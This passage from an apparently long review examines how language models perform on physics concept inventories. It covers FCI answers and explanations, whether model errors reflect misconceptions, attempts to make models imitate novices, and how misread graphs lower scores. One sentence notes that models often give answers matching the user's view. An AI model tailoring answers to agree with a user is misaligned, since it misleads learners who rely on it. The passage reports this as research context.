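A more serious problem is that there are no physicists' answers for comparison. The rule assumes that an expert would write 30 brief explanations without a false or careless statement, but nobody knows how many experts would. GPT-4's 26 passes would be slightly below expert level if physicists averaged 29, but above it if they averaged 25. Physics qualifications alone don't guarantee correct answers, since three of the 16 physics graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed did not understand Newton's third law.

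The rule also favors shorter explanations, because they leave less room for mistakes. West noticed that GPT-4 was more concise than GPT-3.5 and thought this might have helped it. A better test would ask physicists and models for explanations of similar length, mix them, and have several judges mark them without knowing whether a physicist or a model wrote each one.

### Right reasoning with the wrong letter

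Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, compared GPT-4's answer choices with its explanations on a larger scale. They uploaded pictures of the FCI items and asked about each one 40 times in fresh conversations, which gave 1,200 answers. They looked for false positives (right choice, wrong reasoning) and false negatives (wrong choice, right reasoning).

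They found only one false positive. A woman pushes a box across a floor at constant speed, then doubles her push, and GPT-4 correctly answered that the box keeps speeding up. It reasoned that doubling the force doubles the acceleration, but the box's initial acceleration was zero, so doubling it would still give zero. If she first pushes with 200 newtons against 200 newtons of friction, the net force is zero. Doubling the push to 400 newtons leaves a net force of 200 newtons, which accelerates the box.

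False negatives occurred on 14 items. For the ball on a string, GPT-4 correctly explained in all 40 runs that the ball would leave along the tangent, but it picked the same wrong path from the figure every time. The paper's counts add up to 686 correct letters, or 57%, far below the 93% West got after describing the figures in words. GPT-4 chose the right letter 75% of the time on the ten items without figures and 48% of the time on the 20 with them.

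Some of GPT-4's wrong choices came with sound reasoning, but others reflected mistakes in physics. One item without a figure asks about the forces on an office chair at rest, and in 33 of the 40 runs GPT-4 chose an option in which the air exerts a net downward force on the chair. The version of GPT-4 that West tested had answered that item correctly. Aldazharova and colleagues give their model's release date as 14 March 2023, but the public could not yet upload images to GPT-4 on that date, so they must have used a later version.

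Hestenes and colleagues worried mainly about false positives among students, so they treated a low or middling FCI score as an upper bound on understanding. GPT-4's results with figures suggest the opposite problem, since its answer choices understate how often it stated the right principle. The low score is still fair, because a textbook would say "along the tangent" about almost any such problem, and the item tests whether someone can find the tangent in this one.

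The count of one false positive also depends on how strictly the markers judged the explanations. Aldazharova and colleagues seem to have judged the reasoning as a whole, whereas West failed an explanation for any false statement. GPT-3.5's answer about the rocket fails West's test, but a marker who considered only the steps leading to the answer could call it sound. The 2024 paper also does not report how often separate markers agreed.

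### Sorting problems and sharing physicists' attitudes

Researchers can also tell experts from beginners by how they group physics problems. In a classic experiment, Chi and colleagues asked people to sort problems into groups according to how they would solve them. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes the participants as eight students who had just finished a first semester of physics and eight advanced doctoral students. Everyone sorted the problems twice, to check consistency, and then explained their groups. The beginners tended to group problems by surface features, such as the objects in them, while the doctoral students grouped them by the underlying physics.

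In 2025, Kortemeyer tried a version of this sorting experiment on GPT-5 Thinking. The original problems were no longer available, so Kortemeyer uploaded 60 questions from two old final exams and used the original instruction. The model sorted them into 18 groups, with names such as "Energy / Work / Power", "Fluids & buoyancy" and "Circuits". Kortemeyer judged the result "not novice-like" because the groups reflected solution methods instead of surface features.

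The model's groups resemble textbook chapters at least as much as they resemble experts' groups. The optics group, for example, combines polarisation and lenses, whose equations have little in common. Many students who could not solve the problems could probably sort them by chapter. Kortemeyer did not have students or physicists sort the same 60 questions, so it is unclear whether the model's groups were closer to those of experts or of well-organised beginners. Kortemeyer also warns that the original result is notoriously hard to replicate even with people.

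Kortemeyer then gave GPT-5 Thinking the Colorado Learning Attitudes about Science Survey (CLASS), which asks students how far they agree with statements about learning physics. An answer is favourable if it matches the view of expert physicists. In five separate runs, all the model's answers were favourable.

The expert group here is small. According to *Investigating society's educational debts due to racism and sexism in student attitudes* (2021), the survey's developers interviewed three physicists to check the statements, then had 16 physicists with experience or interest in teaching take it to confirm the scoring. The paper argues that three interviews are too few to establish which attitudes physics courses should encourage.

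A language model's perfect score is also less surprising than it sounds. One survey statement is that the respondent studies physics to gain knowledge that will help in everyday life. A model has no everyday life, so its agreement can only reflect what a keen physicist would answer. Even students who have not yet taken university physics can predict those answers fairly well, whatever they believe themselves. Kortemeyer makes the same point more gently, noting that the survey was designed for humans and that the result concerns the attitudes a model simulates.

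### From an expert's score to an expert's understanding

The case for saying that a model understands mechanics usually takes this form:

1. The model answers and explains FCI items about as well as an expert.
2. People who can do that understand basic mechanics.
3. Therefore the model understands basic mechanics.

Researchers can dispute the first step for the reasons already given. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if the second step also holds for models, and all the evidence for that step comes from people.

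Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this objection precisely in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A concept such as Newton's third law covers endlessly many cases, but a test can ask about only a few. A few are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If a handful of questions catches every misunderstanding that people actually have, anyone who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone.

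In their notation, f is one way of interpreting a concept, f* is the correct way, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f is in F_h and f agrees with f* on every question in S ⟹ f = f*

The argument fails for an interpretation outside F_h. Suppose a program applies the rule "the forces are equal whenever two vehicles are involved, and otherwise the heavier object pushes harder". It would correctly answer any number of questions about trucks and cars, then fail on a person leaning against a wall. Students don't use that rule, so a test based on interviews with students would not be designed to detect it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of success potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

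They also looked for it in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. In those cases, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of examples (guessing would get half wrong) and failed 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example.

The formal argument applies to physics better than this experiment does. The experiment assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and physics education research exists largely because this assumption is false. Many students can recite Newton's third law and still choose the option in which the truck pushes harder. So in physics, a model's failure to use a concept it can define is not evidence that it misunderstands in an inhuman way. Errors that people don't make, such as GPT-3.5's circling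 rocket, would be stronger evidence.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, approach the problem from the theory of measurement. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. In a standard model of a test, the score on item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + noise

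where ξ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, αᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and λᵢ how strongly the item depends on the ability. Before comparing two groups' abilities, a researcher has to show that these numbers are the same for both. This property is called measurement invariance.

The FCI probably lacks invariance when its items include figures. In the 1,200 runs, GPT-4 was always right on three of the four items on Newton's third law, which students find hard, and always wrong on the item about a ball on a string. It is hard to imagine a student with that profile. We don't yet know whether invariance holds when the figures are described in words. Finding out would take results from many different models, because 40 runs of one model count as only one test-taker.

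Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and build new ones for it. Kortemeyer and colleagues also see a case for tests designed for AI, but think that a comparison with students is more useful to physics teachers than the benchmarks engineers use. For a teacher who only wants to know whether students can get a chatbot to answer a quiz, its score on similar questions is enough, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score predicts this. But a teacher who wants to rely on the chatbot for questions unlike those on the test needs evidence that it can answer those too.

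West asked a narrower question, whether ChatGPT could "project" an understanding of physics. A model could do this with or without real understanding, and its answers would look the same to an observer. West concluded that GPT-3.5 projected understanding on some FCI items but not across the test, and that GPT-4 could respond like an expert on whatever part of understanding the test captures. The FCI doesn't measure other signs of expertise, such as using metaphor and moving between graphs, equations and words.

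Some philosophers would say that this caution goes too far. West mentions semantic inferentialism, the view that having a concept means being able to draw and defend the right inferences with it. On this view, a model that consistently gave an expert's reasons would have the concept. In one small test of consistency, West changed irrelevant details in some items, such as replacing a boy throwing a steel ball with a girl tossing a rock, and GPT-4's answers hardly changed.

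It did worse when West left the style of a physics problem behind. West wrote as a parent who had been racing toys off a table with a toddler. The parent's big truck landed much further away than the child's little car, and the parent asked whether this was because the truck was bulkier. GPT-4 suggested that it was, since a heavier truck would have more momentum and so travel further. But the distance is

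d = v × √(2h ÷ g)

where v is the speed at the edge, h the height of the table and g the acceleration due to gravity. The mass does not appear. From a table 75 cm high, either toy falls for about 0.39 seconds, so the truck must have left the edge faster, presumably because an adult was pushing it. Given equal pushes, the heavier truck would have left more slowly and landed closer.

GPT-4 had correctly answered an FCI item about two balls of different mass rolling off a table. West admits that the toy question is harder, because it requires working backwards from the landing points to the speeds, and notes that other people got better answers with different wording. West tried only three informal questions, all on a model from March 2023. Rewriting every FCI item informally and giving both versions to students, physicists and current models would show whether the change of style lowers models'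 scores more than people's.

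## Reading the wrong answers for misconceptions about motion and force

GPT-3.5 got 12 of the 30 items on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) wrong in January 2023. Kortemeyer published the option it chose on every item, so a physics teacher can look up what each wrong choice would suggest about a student. Kortemeyer concluded from these choices that the model had many of a beginner's preconceptions. West read GPT-3.5's written explanations and came to nearly the opposite view.

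### From a wrong option to a diagnosis

In three of the wrong answers, an object moves off at once in the direction of a new force, whatever it was doing before. Two of them concern a hockey puck that slides over frictionless ice until someone kicks it sideways. Suppose the puck is sliding east at 5 m/s, and the same kick would send a resting puck north at 12 m/s. The kick adds the northward velocity and leaves the eastward velocity alone, so the puck moves off along a slanting line at

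√(5² + 12²) = 13 m/s

GPT-3.5's answers imply that the puck heads due north at 12 m/s, as if the kick had cancelled its eastward motion. The third answer is about a rocket that drifts sideways and then fires its engine at right angles to its path. GPT-3.5 answered that the rocket would move in a straight line in the direction of the thrust, but the correct path is a parabola.

GPT-3.5 made a related error about the rocket's path after its engine stops. If the rocket was drifting sideways at 30 m/s and has gained 40 m/s in the direction of the thrust, it is moving at 50 m/s along a slanting line. With no force acting on it, it keeps that speed and direction. GPT-3.5 chose the path on which the rocket returns to its original sideways motion, which would require it to lose the 40 m/s without any force.

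Kortemeyer's next type of misconception is that the more active body exerts the larger force. In one item, two students sit facing each other on office chairs, and the heavier one pushes off against the other's knees. GPT-3.5 answered that the student who pushes exerts the greater force. By Newton's third law the forces are equal, as they are for the truck and the car. The active student is also the heavier one, so the wrong answer doesn't show whether the test-taker attributes the greater force to activity or to mass.

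Kortemeyer's other example of this type fits less well. A woman pushes a box across a floor at constant speed, and GPT-3.5 answered that her push is greater than the total resistance. The two forces must be equal, because a greater push would make the box speed up. Both forces act on the box, so this is a mistake about Newton's first law, whereas the office-chair question tests the third.

The last type confuses a single force with the net force, the sum of all the forces on an object, taking their directions into account. A puck sliding at constant velocity has no net force on it, but gravity still pulls it down and the ice pushes it up equally hard. GPT-3.5 answered that no forces act on the puck. In another item, a small car pushes a broken-down truck at a steady speed, and GPT-3.5 chose the option in which neither vehicle exerts a force on the other. But the car has to keep pushing to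 balance the friction and air resistance on the truck. Teachers usually address this confusion with free-body diagrams, in which students draw one object and an arrow for every force on it.

Kortemeyer attributes the sudden turns and the returning rocket to the impetus idea, the belief that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. The test's designers classify only the returning rocket that way. They assign the sudden turns to a different misconception, that the last force to act determines the motion.

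Two other answers fit the impetus idea better. In one, the upward force on a ball thrown straight up steadily weakens until the ball reaches the top. Kortemeyer mentions this answer only as a sign of unstable concepts. In the other, which Kortemeyer does not discuss, a rocket in deep space keeps slowing down after its engine stops. Going by its choices alone, GPT-3.5 resembled a student even more than Kortemeyer's list suggests.

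But GPT-3.5 did not apply the impetus idea consistently. When asked which forces act on a tennis ball after it has left the racket, it correctly left out the force of the hit. It also gave the kicked puck no forward force. A student who firmly believed that a thrown ball carries the force of the throw would probably say the same about the tennis ball and the puck.

### Two blocks that match speeds once

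The last two of the twelve wrong answers were on items about sliding blocks. The first item asks whether two blocks ever have the same speed. Kortemeyer's numerical version gives the blocks' positions every 0.20 seconds, and these speeds follow from those positions.

| Interval | Distance, block A | Average speed, block A | Distance, block B | Average speed, block B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.20 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |
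| 2 to 3 | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 3 to 4 | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 4 to 5 | 0.50 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5 to 6 | 0.60 m | 3.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 6 to 7 | 0.70 m | 3.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.0 m/s |

The speeds match once, between instants 3 and 4. If block A accelerates steadily, its speed rises from 1.75 to 2.25 m/s during that interval and passes 2.0 m/s in the middle.

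Three of the wrong options name instant 2, instant 5 or both. The blocks are side by side at those instants, at 0.38 and 1.58 metres, so these options attract students who confuse being in the same place with having the same speed. GPT-3.5 chose none of them and answered that the speeds never match. Its method was correct, but its list of distances for block A was wrong. The list left out the one distance that matched block B's, had seven entries although seven positions have only six gaps between them, and included 0.30 and 0.50 twice each. A teacher who saw only the answer might suspect a problem with the concept of speed.

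In West's second study, GPT-4 calculated everything on this item correctly but drew the wrong conclusion at the last step. The failure depended partly on chance or wording. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the whole test 14 times with their own descriptions of the figures, and it got this item right in five runs (36%).

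GPT-4 got the other block item wrong all 14 times, which looks like more than a random slip. The item asks for a comparison of the accelerations of two blocks that move at different but constant speeds, so both accelerations are zero. However, Kieser and colleagues do not report which wrong option GPT-4 chose, and their description of the figure may have caused the errors.

### Misconception, imitated text or slip

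Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, agreed with Kortemeyer. They found that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with an accurate grasp of the theory but often went wrong when it applied the theory to a particular situation, with many of the same misconceptions as students. A longer web version, Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt's *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, adds a chemistry test and gives more detail. GPT-3.5 averaged 51% on the FCI, but its scores varied widely by concept:

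- Newton's third law: 88%
- Newton's first law: 63%
- combining forces: 63%
- kinds of force: 50%
- kinematics, the description of motion: 23%
- Newton's second law: 19%

GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses are quite different from a typical student's. Students find Newton's third law especially hard, yet it was GPT-3.5's best topic. In Kortemeyer's run, the model correctly answered the item about the truck and the car but got the one about the office chairs wrong. Before instruction, nearly 75% of West's students thought that the truck pushes harder than the car.

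The GPT-3.5 answers that Wheeler and colleagues quote include errors that students make. In one run, GPT-3.5 found the speed of the kicked puck by adding the two speeds as plain numbers, which would give 17 m/s in the example above instead of the correct 13 m/s. In another, it treated the brief kick as a lasting force that bends the puck's path while the speed stays at 5 m/s. Kortemeyer's run gave the equivalent of 12 m/s. Each answer could come from a student with a recognisable misconception, but no single misconception produces all three.

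The web version also suggests a cause other than misconception. In one answer about the rocket, GPT-3.5 wrote that the sideways thrust would make it move in a circle at constant speed. This would be correct for a satellite in a circular orbit. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the question for another common type of rocket question. Such an error comes from imitating the wrong text, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer a question that doesn't mention a rocket.

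In the second study, West examined all 15 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers. Almost all the explanations went wrong in a way that seemed "random or self-inconsistent". West argues that a person's wrong answer often has an internal logic but starts from a false premise. In West's first study, the worst explanations mixed true statements with irrelevant ones and sometimes reached conclusions that contradicted their own argument. Changing irrelevant words in a question could also change GPT-3.5's wrong answers, but generally not its right ones.

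The two sides looked at different evidence. Kortemeyer relied mainly on the chosen options, and the FCI's designers wrote most of the wrong options to match misconceptions. Someone who picked wrong options at random would therefore also appear to have misconceptions. A pattern across several items is better evidence. GPT-3.5's wrong answers on the two puck items and the rocket item all matched the "last force" idea, which would happen only one time in 64 if it had chosen at random among the four wrong options on each. This supports Kortemeyer's interpretation, although anyone searching twelve wrong answers for a pattern has many chances to find one.

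West's reading of the explanations is more informative, but it is one person's judgement, with no set of student explanations for comparison. Students are not perfectly consistent either. On the "knowledge in pieces" view, a student may use the impetus idea for a ball but not for a puck, so GPT-3.5's inconsistency between items doesn't rule out a resemblance. Contradictions within a single explanation, and changes when someone merely rewords the question, are harder to reconcile with a student's misconception. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers looked like a student's, but I see little sign of a stable wrong idea behind them.

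A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. López-Simó and Rezende (2024), in *Challenging ChatGPT with different typologies of physics education questions*, asked GPT-3.5 five open questions ten times each. In one, a ship is sinking in a wide river with a steady current, and a person must choose between swimming to a lifeboat drifting 10 metres ahead of the ship and one drifting 10 metres behind. Everything drifts with the water, so both boats take the same time to reach. At a swimming speed of 0.5 m/s relative to the water, that time is 20 seconds, whatever the speed of the current.

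Asked to choose between a boat ahead and a boat behind on a river, GPT-3.5 chose the boat behind in nine of ten runs, with very similar wording each time. This looks like the everyday mistake of judging the motion from the riverbank. But the question suggests that mistake by describing the boat ahead as moving away and the boat behind as approaching. Removing those descriptions and asking again would show whether the model was only following the wording. On a calculation with several steps, GPT-3.5 was wrong all ten times, in different ways. The correct compression of a spring was 11 centimetres, but the model's answers included 75 centimetres, a negative length and the square root of a negative number.

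Several checks together could separate the possible causes of an error.

| Check | Held misconception | Imitated text | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Same error nearly every time | Often the same error | Error comes and goes |
| Change the objects but keep the physics | Error remains | Error disappears with the familiar wording | No clear pattern |
| Read the working | Sound steps from a false idea | Steps that suit another problem | Sound method with a faulty step |
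| Ask a new question to which the false idea applies | Predictable wrong answer | Depends on the wording | Usually right |

A researcher could replace the rocket with a sledge on frictionless ice and the engine with a fan that always blows north. If the circular path then disappeared from the answers, the word "rocket" probably caused it. West's rewording of some items was a partial check of this kind, but none of the 2023 studies ran the full set.

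The first check is weak on its own. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose a way to measure how far a class's wrong answers cluster on one option. They use entropy, a measure of randomness from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the class that chose wrong option i. Suppose 4 of 20 students answer correctly. H is 0.26 if the other 16 all choose the same wrong option, and 1.86 if they split evenly among four wrong options. Diener and colleagues looked at the items on a standard mechanics test where wrong answers were most concentrated, and found that most of those wrong answers matched a misconception that researchers had documented in interviews.

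Wrong answers concentrated on one option are weaker evidence of a misconception when they come from repeated runs of one model. In a class, this concentration shows that many people made the same error separately, whereas 30 runs all test the same model. GPT-5.2 gave 30 identical wrong answers about the drone and the boat, for an entropy of zero, but it had misread the picture. Tufino and colleagues also found that models' errors clustered on one wrong option, while students' errors were more spread out.

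### Arguing with a wrong answer

Teachers can also use conversation to find out what lies behind an error. In *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, Gregorcic and Pendrill (2023) asked ChatGPT for the acceleration of a teddy bear at the highest point of a throw. The answer is 9.8 m/s² downwards, the same as during the rest of the flight, but many students answer zero because the bear stops there for an instant. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. The bear is rising at 0.98 m/s a tenth of a second before the top and falling at the same speed a tenth of a second after it, so its velocity changes by 1.96 m/s in 0.2 seconds, which is 9.8 m/s².

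ChatGPT's replies in late 2022 were fluent but often contradicted each other. Gregorcic and Pendrill then tried Socratic dialogue, in which a teacher asks leading questions so that a student can discover the error, but had little success. A student who thinks the acceleration is zero usually has a reason that a teacher can address, but there is no settled idea to correct when a model contradicts itself from one reply to the next.

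Later models handled both the question and the conversation better. In *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills*, Gregorcic, Polverini and Sarlah (2024) put the teddy bear question to GPT-4 in ten separate conversations, and it answered correctly every time. They had to find a harder question, which was to describe the velocity-time graph of a ball that falls, bounces and rises to its original height.

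If upwards is positive, the ball's velocity falls steadily from zero to, say, −5 m/s, jumps to +5 m/s at the bounce, and then falls steadily to zero again. The graph slopes downwards before and after the bounce because gravity always acts downwards. GPT-4 wrote that the slope after the bounce was positive. A positive velocity with a positive slope would keep growing, so the ball could never stop at the top. When the researchers pointed this out, GPT-4 corrected itself. When they then asked it to compare the two slopes, it repeated the error, and it corrected itself again after a further question.

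Gregorcic and colleagues note that students also return to old errors after an apparent breakthrough, which makes the model useful for training teachers. GPT-4's relapse seems more systematic than a slip, and may come from linking "slowing down" with a slope of the opposite sign. But in the same reply, GPT-4 also wrote that the velocity decreases as the ball rises, which contradicts a positive slope. The dialogue therefore shows signs of both a recurring wrong association and the kind of self-contradiction West described.

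The same researchers had 17 trainee teachers in Sweden and Slovenia question GPT-3.5 in April 2023. The trainees considered 16 of the 21 dialogues that began with a wrong answer successful. This is weak evidence that the model's reasoning changed, because a leading question can reveal the answer the teacher wants, and models often give answers that match the user's view.

### Asking a model to answer as a novice

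A model that could imitate students' errors on request would let teachers try out questions before class. In the first study, West told ChatGPT to answer as a high-school novice who had not studied physics and did not understand Newton's laws, and repeated the request after each question. Without this reminder, ChatGPT kept giving the expert answer to the item about the truck and the car.

West compared the answers with those of students who had taken the FCI before the course. On 10 of the 23 usable items, the students' most common answer was correct, so agreement on those items could not show whether the model was imitating a novice. On the other 13, GPT-3.5 chose the students' most common wrong answer only four times.

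Since a class may have more than one popular wrong answer, West also used a finer score. For each of the 13 items, the model earned points equal to the share of students who had chosen the same answer:

score = 100 × (total share choosing the model's answers) ÷ (total share choosing the most common answers)

A model that always picked the students' most common answer would score 100. GPT-3.5 scored 63, and West put the score for random guessing at 58. GPT-4 scored 36 because it kept giving correct answers, which few novices had chosen.

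The score of 58 for random guessing looks high. The shares for an item's five options add up to 1, so a random guess earns 0.2 points on average, however the students answered. A score of 58 would then mean that an average of 34% of the class (0.2 ÷ 0.58) chose the most common answer. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly 75% who thought the truck pushes harder, unless students were very evenly divided on most other items. If the most common answers averaged 50%, random guessing would score 40, and GPT-3.5's 63 would be a respectable imitation of the students. West may have defined guessing differently, and did not publish the full distribution of answers.

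The explanations were unconvincing in any case. GPT-3.5 regularly mentioned Newton's laws by name, like a student who had heard of them but could not apply them. GPT-4 mostly avoided the names but presented the correct physics as common sense. West suspects that training text contains many experts explaining physics and some confused students, but few people who say they have never heard of Newton's laws and then reason without them. A similar difficulty arose in mathematics. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, researchers could not get ChatGPT to repeat a boy's mistake in Plato's puzzle about doubling a square.

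Kieser and colleagues first told GPT-4 to answer as a type of student. It averaged 24.9 out of 30 with no role, 24.3 as an engineering student and 24.3 as a tenth-grader, so the roles made no meaningful difference. Telling it to answer with a specific misconception produced many more wrong answers. For example, when told to answer as a person with the impetus idea, GPT-4 chose the path on which a ball released from a string keeps circling.

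GPT-4's wrong answers did not always match the misconception it was given. When given the misconception that the stronger party in an interaction exerts the greater force, it failed almost every item, though only four of the 30 items test Newton's third law. A real student with that belief could still know that a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate, so GPT-4 seems to have imitated someone who is bad at physics in general. When given a belief in centrifugal force, it scored about as well as with no misconception.

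Kieser and colleagues found that the simulated scores were spread about as widely as real students' scores. However, they report that their real sample of 121 first-semester engineering students averaged 14%, which is less than random guessing would earn and far below the regular Arizona State class's 52% before teaching. Strong misconceptions can push a score below chance on a few items, but such a low average on the whole test suggests a problem with the data or the scoring. Even a perfect match in total scores would not show that the simulated students chose the same wrong options as real ones.

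Newer work has tested that directly, though in school mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated students at four skill levels. The simulations helped predict how difficult an item would be, but the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31% to 47% of items, modestly above chance. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) cites earlier research in which models wrote new distractors that were mathematically valid but often failed to anticipate common student errors.

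*Take Out Your Calculators* also found that models that were weaker at mathematics usually simulated students better than stronger models did, just as GPT-3.5 had outscored GPT-4 in West's novice test. A teacher who wants to predict a class's mistakes may therefore gain little by switching to a stronger model, and answers from a previous year's students remain the safer guide.

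## Testing with graphs and diagrams

Misconceptions cannot explain every wrong answer. On the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), GPT-4 did far better with West's descriptions of the figures than a later version did with the figures themselves. ChatGPT could not accept images until October 2023, so the earliest studies had to use descriptions, which can supply some of the interpretation that the test-taker is meant to do.

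### What a description gives away

Suppose a tram pulls away from a stop. On its velocity-time graph, a straight line climbs from zero to 6 m/s at 4 seconds and then runs level. The question is how far the tram travels in the first 4 seconds. A student has to find the end of the slope, read its position on both axes, and know that the distance is the area under the line:

½ × 4 s × 6 m/s = 12 m

A model told that "the velocity rises steadily from zero to 6 m/s in 4 seconds" does not have to read the values off a graph and only has to find the area. A table of velocities at every half second would turn the question into a series of additions and hide the triangle that makes it easy. A description that mentioned only a slope and a level stretch would not give enough information to answer the question.

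Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, point out that a graph can be put into words in endless ways, and that each leaves something out or adds something. For example, Kortemeyer's numbers for the sliding blocks added subtractions that GPT-3.5 could get wrong, while West's statement that the ball on the string was moving north removed a step. A score based on descriptions may therefore be higher or lower than a score on the original test.

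Polverini and Gregorcic tested GPT-4 on one item that asks for a distance from a velocity-time graph. GPT-4 answered correctly in 10% of runs when given a screenshot and in all 60 runs when given a description. They had picked an item on which GPT-4 always explained the right method, so the gain on other items could be much smaller.

### Marking the reading and the reasoning separately

Researchers now usually test a multimodal model by giving it a screenshot of each question, including the answer options, several times. To find where an answer went wrong, they also have to read the response and check whether the model described the figure correctly, used the right physics, and chose the option that matched its conclusion.

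Polverini and Gregorcic did much of the testing with graphs and diagrams in October 2023, as soon as ChatGPT could accept images. They used the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K), which has 26 five-option items on graphs of position, velocity and acceleration against time. They gave GPT-4 the whole test 60 times, and it averaged 42%. In an earlier study by other researchers, 471 students in a high-school-level physics course averaged 47%.

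They then marked half of the replies, 780 in all, for reasoning and for reading of the graph. A reply failed on reasoning if it contained any error or incomplete statement in the physics, mathematics or logic. It failed on reading only if it misdescribed a graph or did not describe one at all. Although the rule for reasoning was stricter, 70% of replies passed on reasoning and only 31% on reading. Almost half of all the replies combined sound reasoning with a misread graph.

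Replies that ended in the right choice were not much more reliable. Of these, 47% contained a misreading and 17% contained errors in both reading and reasoning. Some of these errors did not affect the result, and others cancelled each other out.

GPT-4's average score does not show how different its results on individual items were from students'. The item that students found easiest, with 70% correct, was one of GPT-4's worst, with 5%. GPT-4 always read that graph correctly but contradicted itself about how velocity changes under constant acceleration, so giving it a perfect description of the graph would not have helped. Two other items tested almost the same skill with different graphs. Students found them about equally hard, but GPT-4's scores on them differed widely.

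### Correct physics with a misread axis

The tram shows how a small misreading can ruin a correct method. Suppose the horizontal grid lines are 2 m/s apart, but a model takes them to be 1 m/s apart. It puts the top of the slope at 3 m/s instead of 6 and calculates

½ × 4 s × 3 m/s = 6 m

The model's method and arithmetic are correct, but its answer of 6 metres is half the true distance. A student who confuses the height of the graph with the distance travelled would also answer 6 metres. If that is one of the options, both would choose it, even though the student needs to learn what the area under the graph means and the model needs the correct scale.

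Other misreadings lead to a distance that is not on the list. If the model read the top as 5 m/s, it would get 10 metres and might find no matching option. GPT-4 chose none of the five options in 8% of its replies, and almost all of these were to the two items that require calculating an area.

### GPT-4o on 54 tests in 35 languages

In a 2025 paper in Physical Review Physics Education Research, Kortemeyer and colleagues compared GPT-4o with students using 54 concept inventories from PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, in all available translations. They submitted 3,662 images, containing 4,674 items, three times each to the August 2024 version of the model. They always wrote the instructions in English because the model did not reliably return answers in the required format when instructed in other languages.

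GPT-4o averaged 71% on the English versions, with scores on individual inventories ranging from 27% to 97%. By subject, it averaged 85% in thermodynamics, 80% in astronomy, 79% in scientific reasoning, 75% in relativity and 35% in laboratory skills. The laboratory and relativity figures are less reliable because the first comes from two tests and the second from one.

Subject mattered less than these averages suggest. GPT-4o scored 32% on a quantum physics test built around graphs of wave functions, but between 60% and 86% on the other quantum tests. To look at the effect of images directly, Kortemeyer and colleagues divided all the items into three groups:

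- text only: 81% correct
- with an image that was not needed: 79%
- with an image that was needed: 49%

GPT-4o's scores barely fell when an item merely included an image, but they dropped when the answer depended on reading it. The size of this drop is less certain because the percentages combine all the languages. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) was available in 32 languages and contributed about a fifth of the items. Two-thirds of its items have figures, and GPT-4o did poorly in some languages, so part of the drop may come from language.

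On the FCI, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese, but its scores of 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi were about what guessing would give. English gave the best score on 27 of the 36 inventories that were also available in another language. Items that were hard in English tended to be hard in other languages. When all three English answers to an item were wrong, 18% of the answers to its translations were right, compared with 82% when all three English answers were right.

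GPT-4o's lower scores in Punjabi could have causes other than weaker physics knowledge. The model had to read Punjabi script from an image while following English instructions, and Kortemeyer and colleagues could not check most of the translations. Giving it the same items as typed text would show how much reading the script lowered its scores. GPT-4o also often switched to English in its explanations. Apart from English, only the Portuguese and Spanish tests got most of their replies in the test language.

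GPT-4o outscored students in 69% of comparisons, but this figure also mixes languages. Each translation was compared separately with the same student average, so GPT-4o's failure on the Tamil FCI lowered the figure as much as a failure in English would have. GPT-4o usually did best in English, so it probably outscored students in more than 69% of the English comparisons.

### Electricity, magnetism and the right hand

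Models can make other errors with figures besides misreading them. In *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024) used the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA), a test in which 30 of the 31 items include a figure showing, for example, a circuit, a magnet or a set of charges. They submitted the test 60 times to GPT-4 in April 2024 and 30 times to GPT-4o in May.

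They scored each reply twice, once by the letter it gave and once by the conclusion it stated in words.

| Test-taker | Score by letter | Score by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 67% |
| 12,214 university students | 53% | – |

The letter given did not match the answer described in 27% of GPT-4's replies and 11% of GPT-4o's. This often happened when the options were arrows with letters beside them. On one item, GPT-4 always reached the right conclusion but gave the wrong letter, so grading by meaning instead of by letter raised its score from 0% to 100%. On another, the same change lowered its score by 40 percentage points, because it had mostly picked the right letter by mistake.

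The score by letter is fairer for comparing chatbots with students, who also lose the mark if they circle the wrong option. The score by meaning is more useful for judging a chatbot as a tutor, because a student who asks it for help reads the explanation.

Polverini and colleagues then examined 420 of GPT-4o's replies to the 14 items it found hardest. They sorted the errors into three kinds, and a reply could contain more than one:

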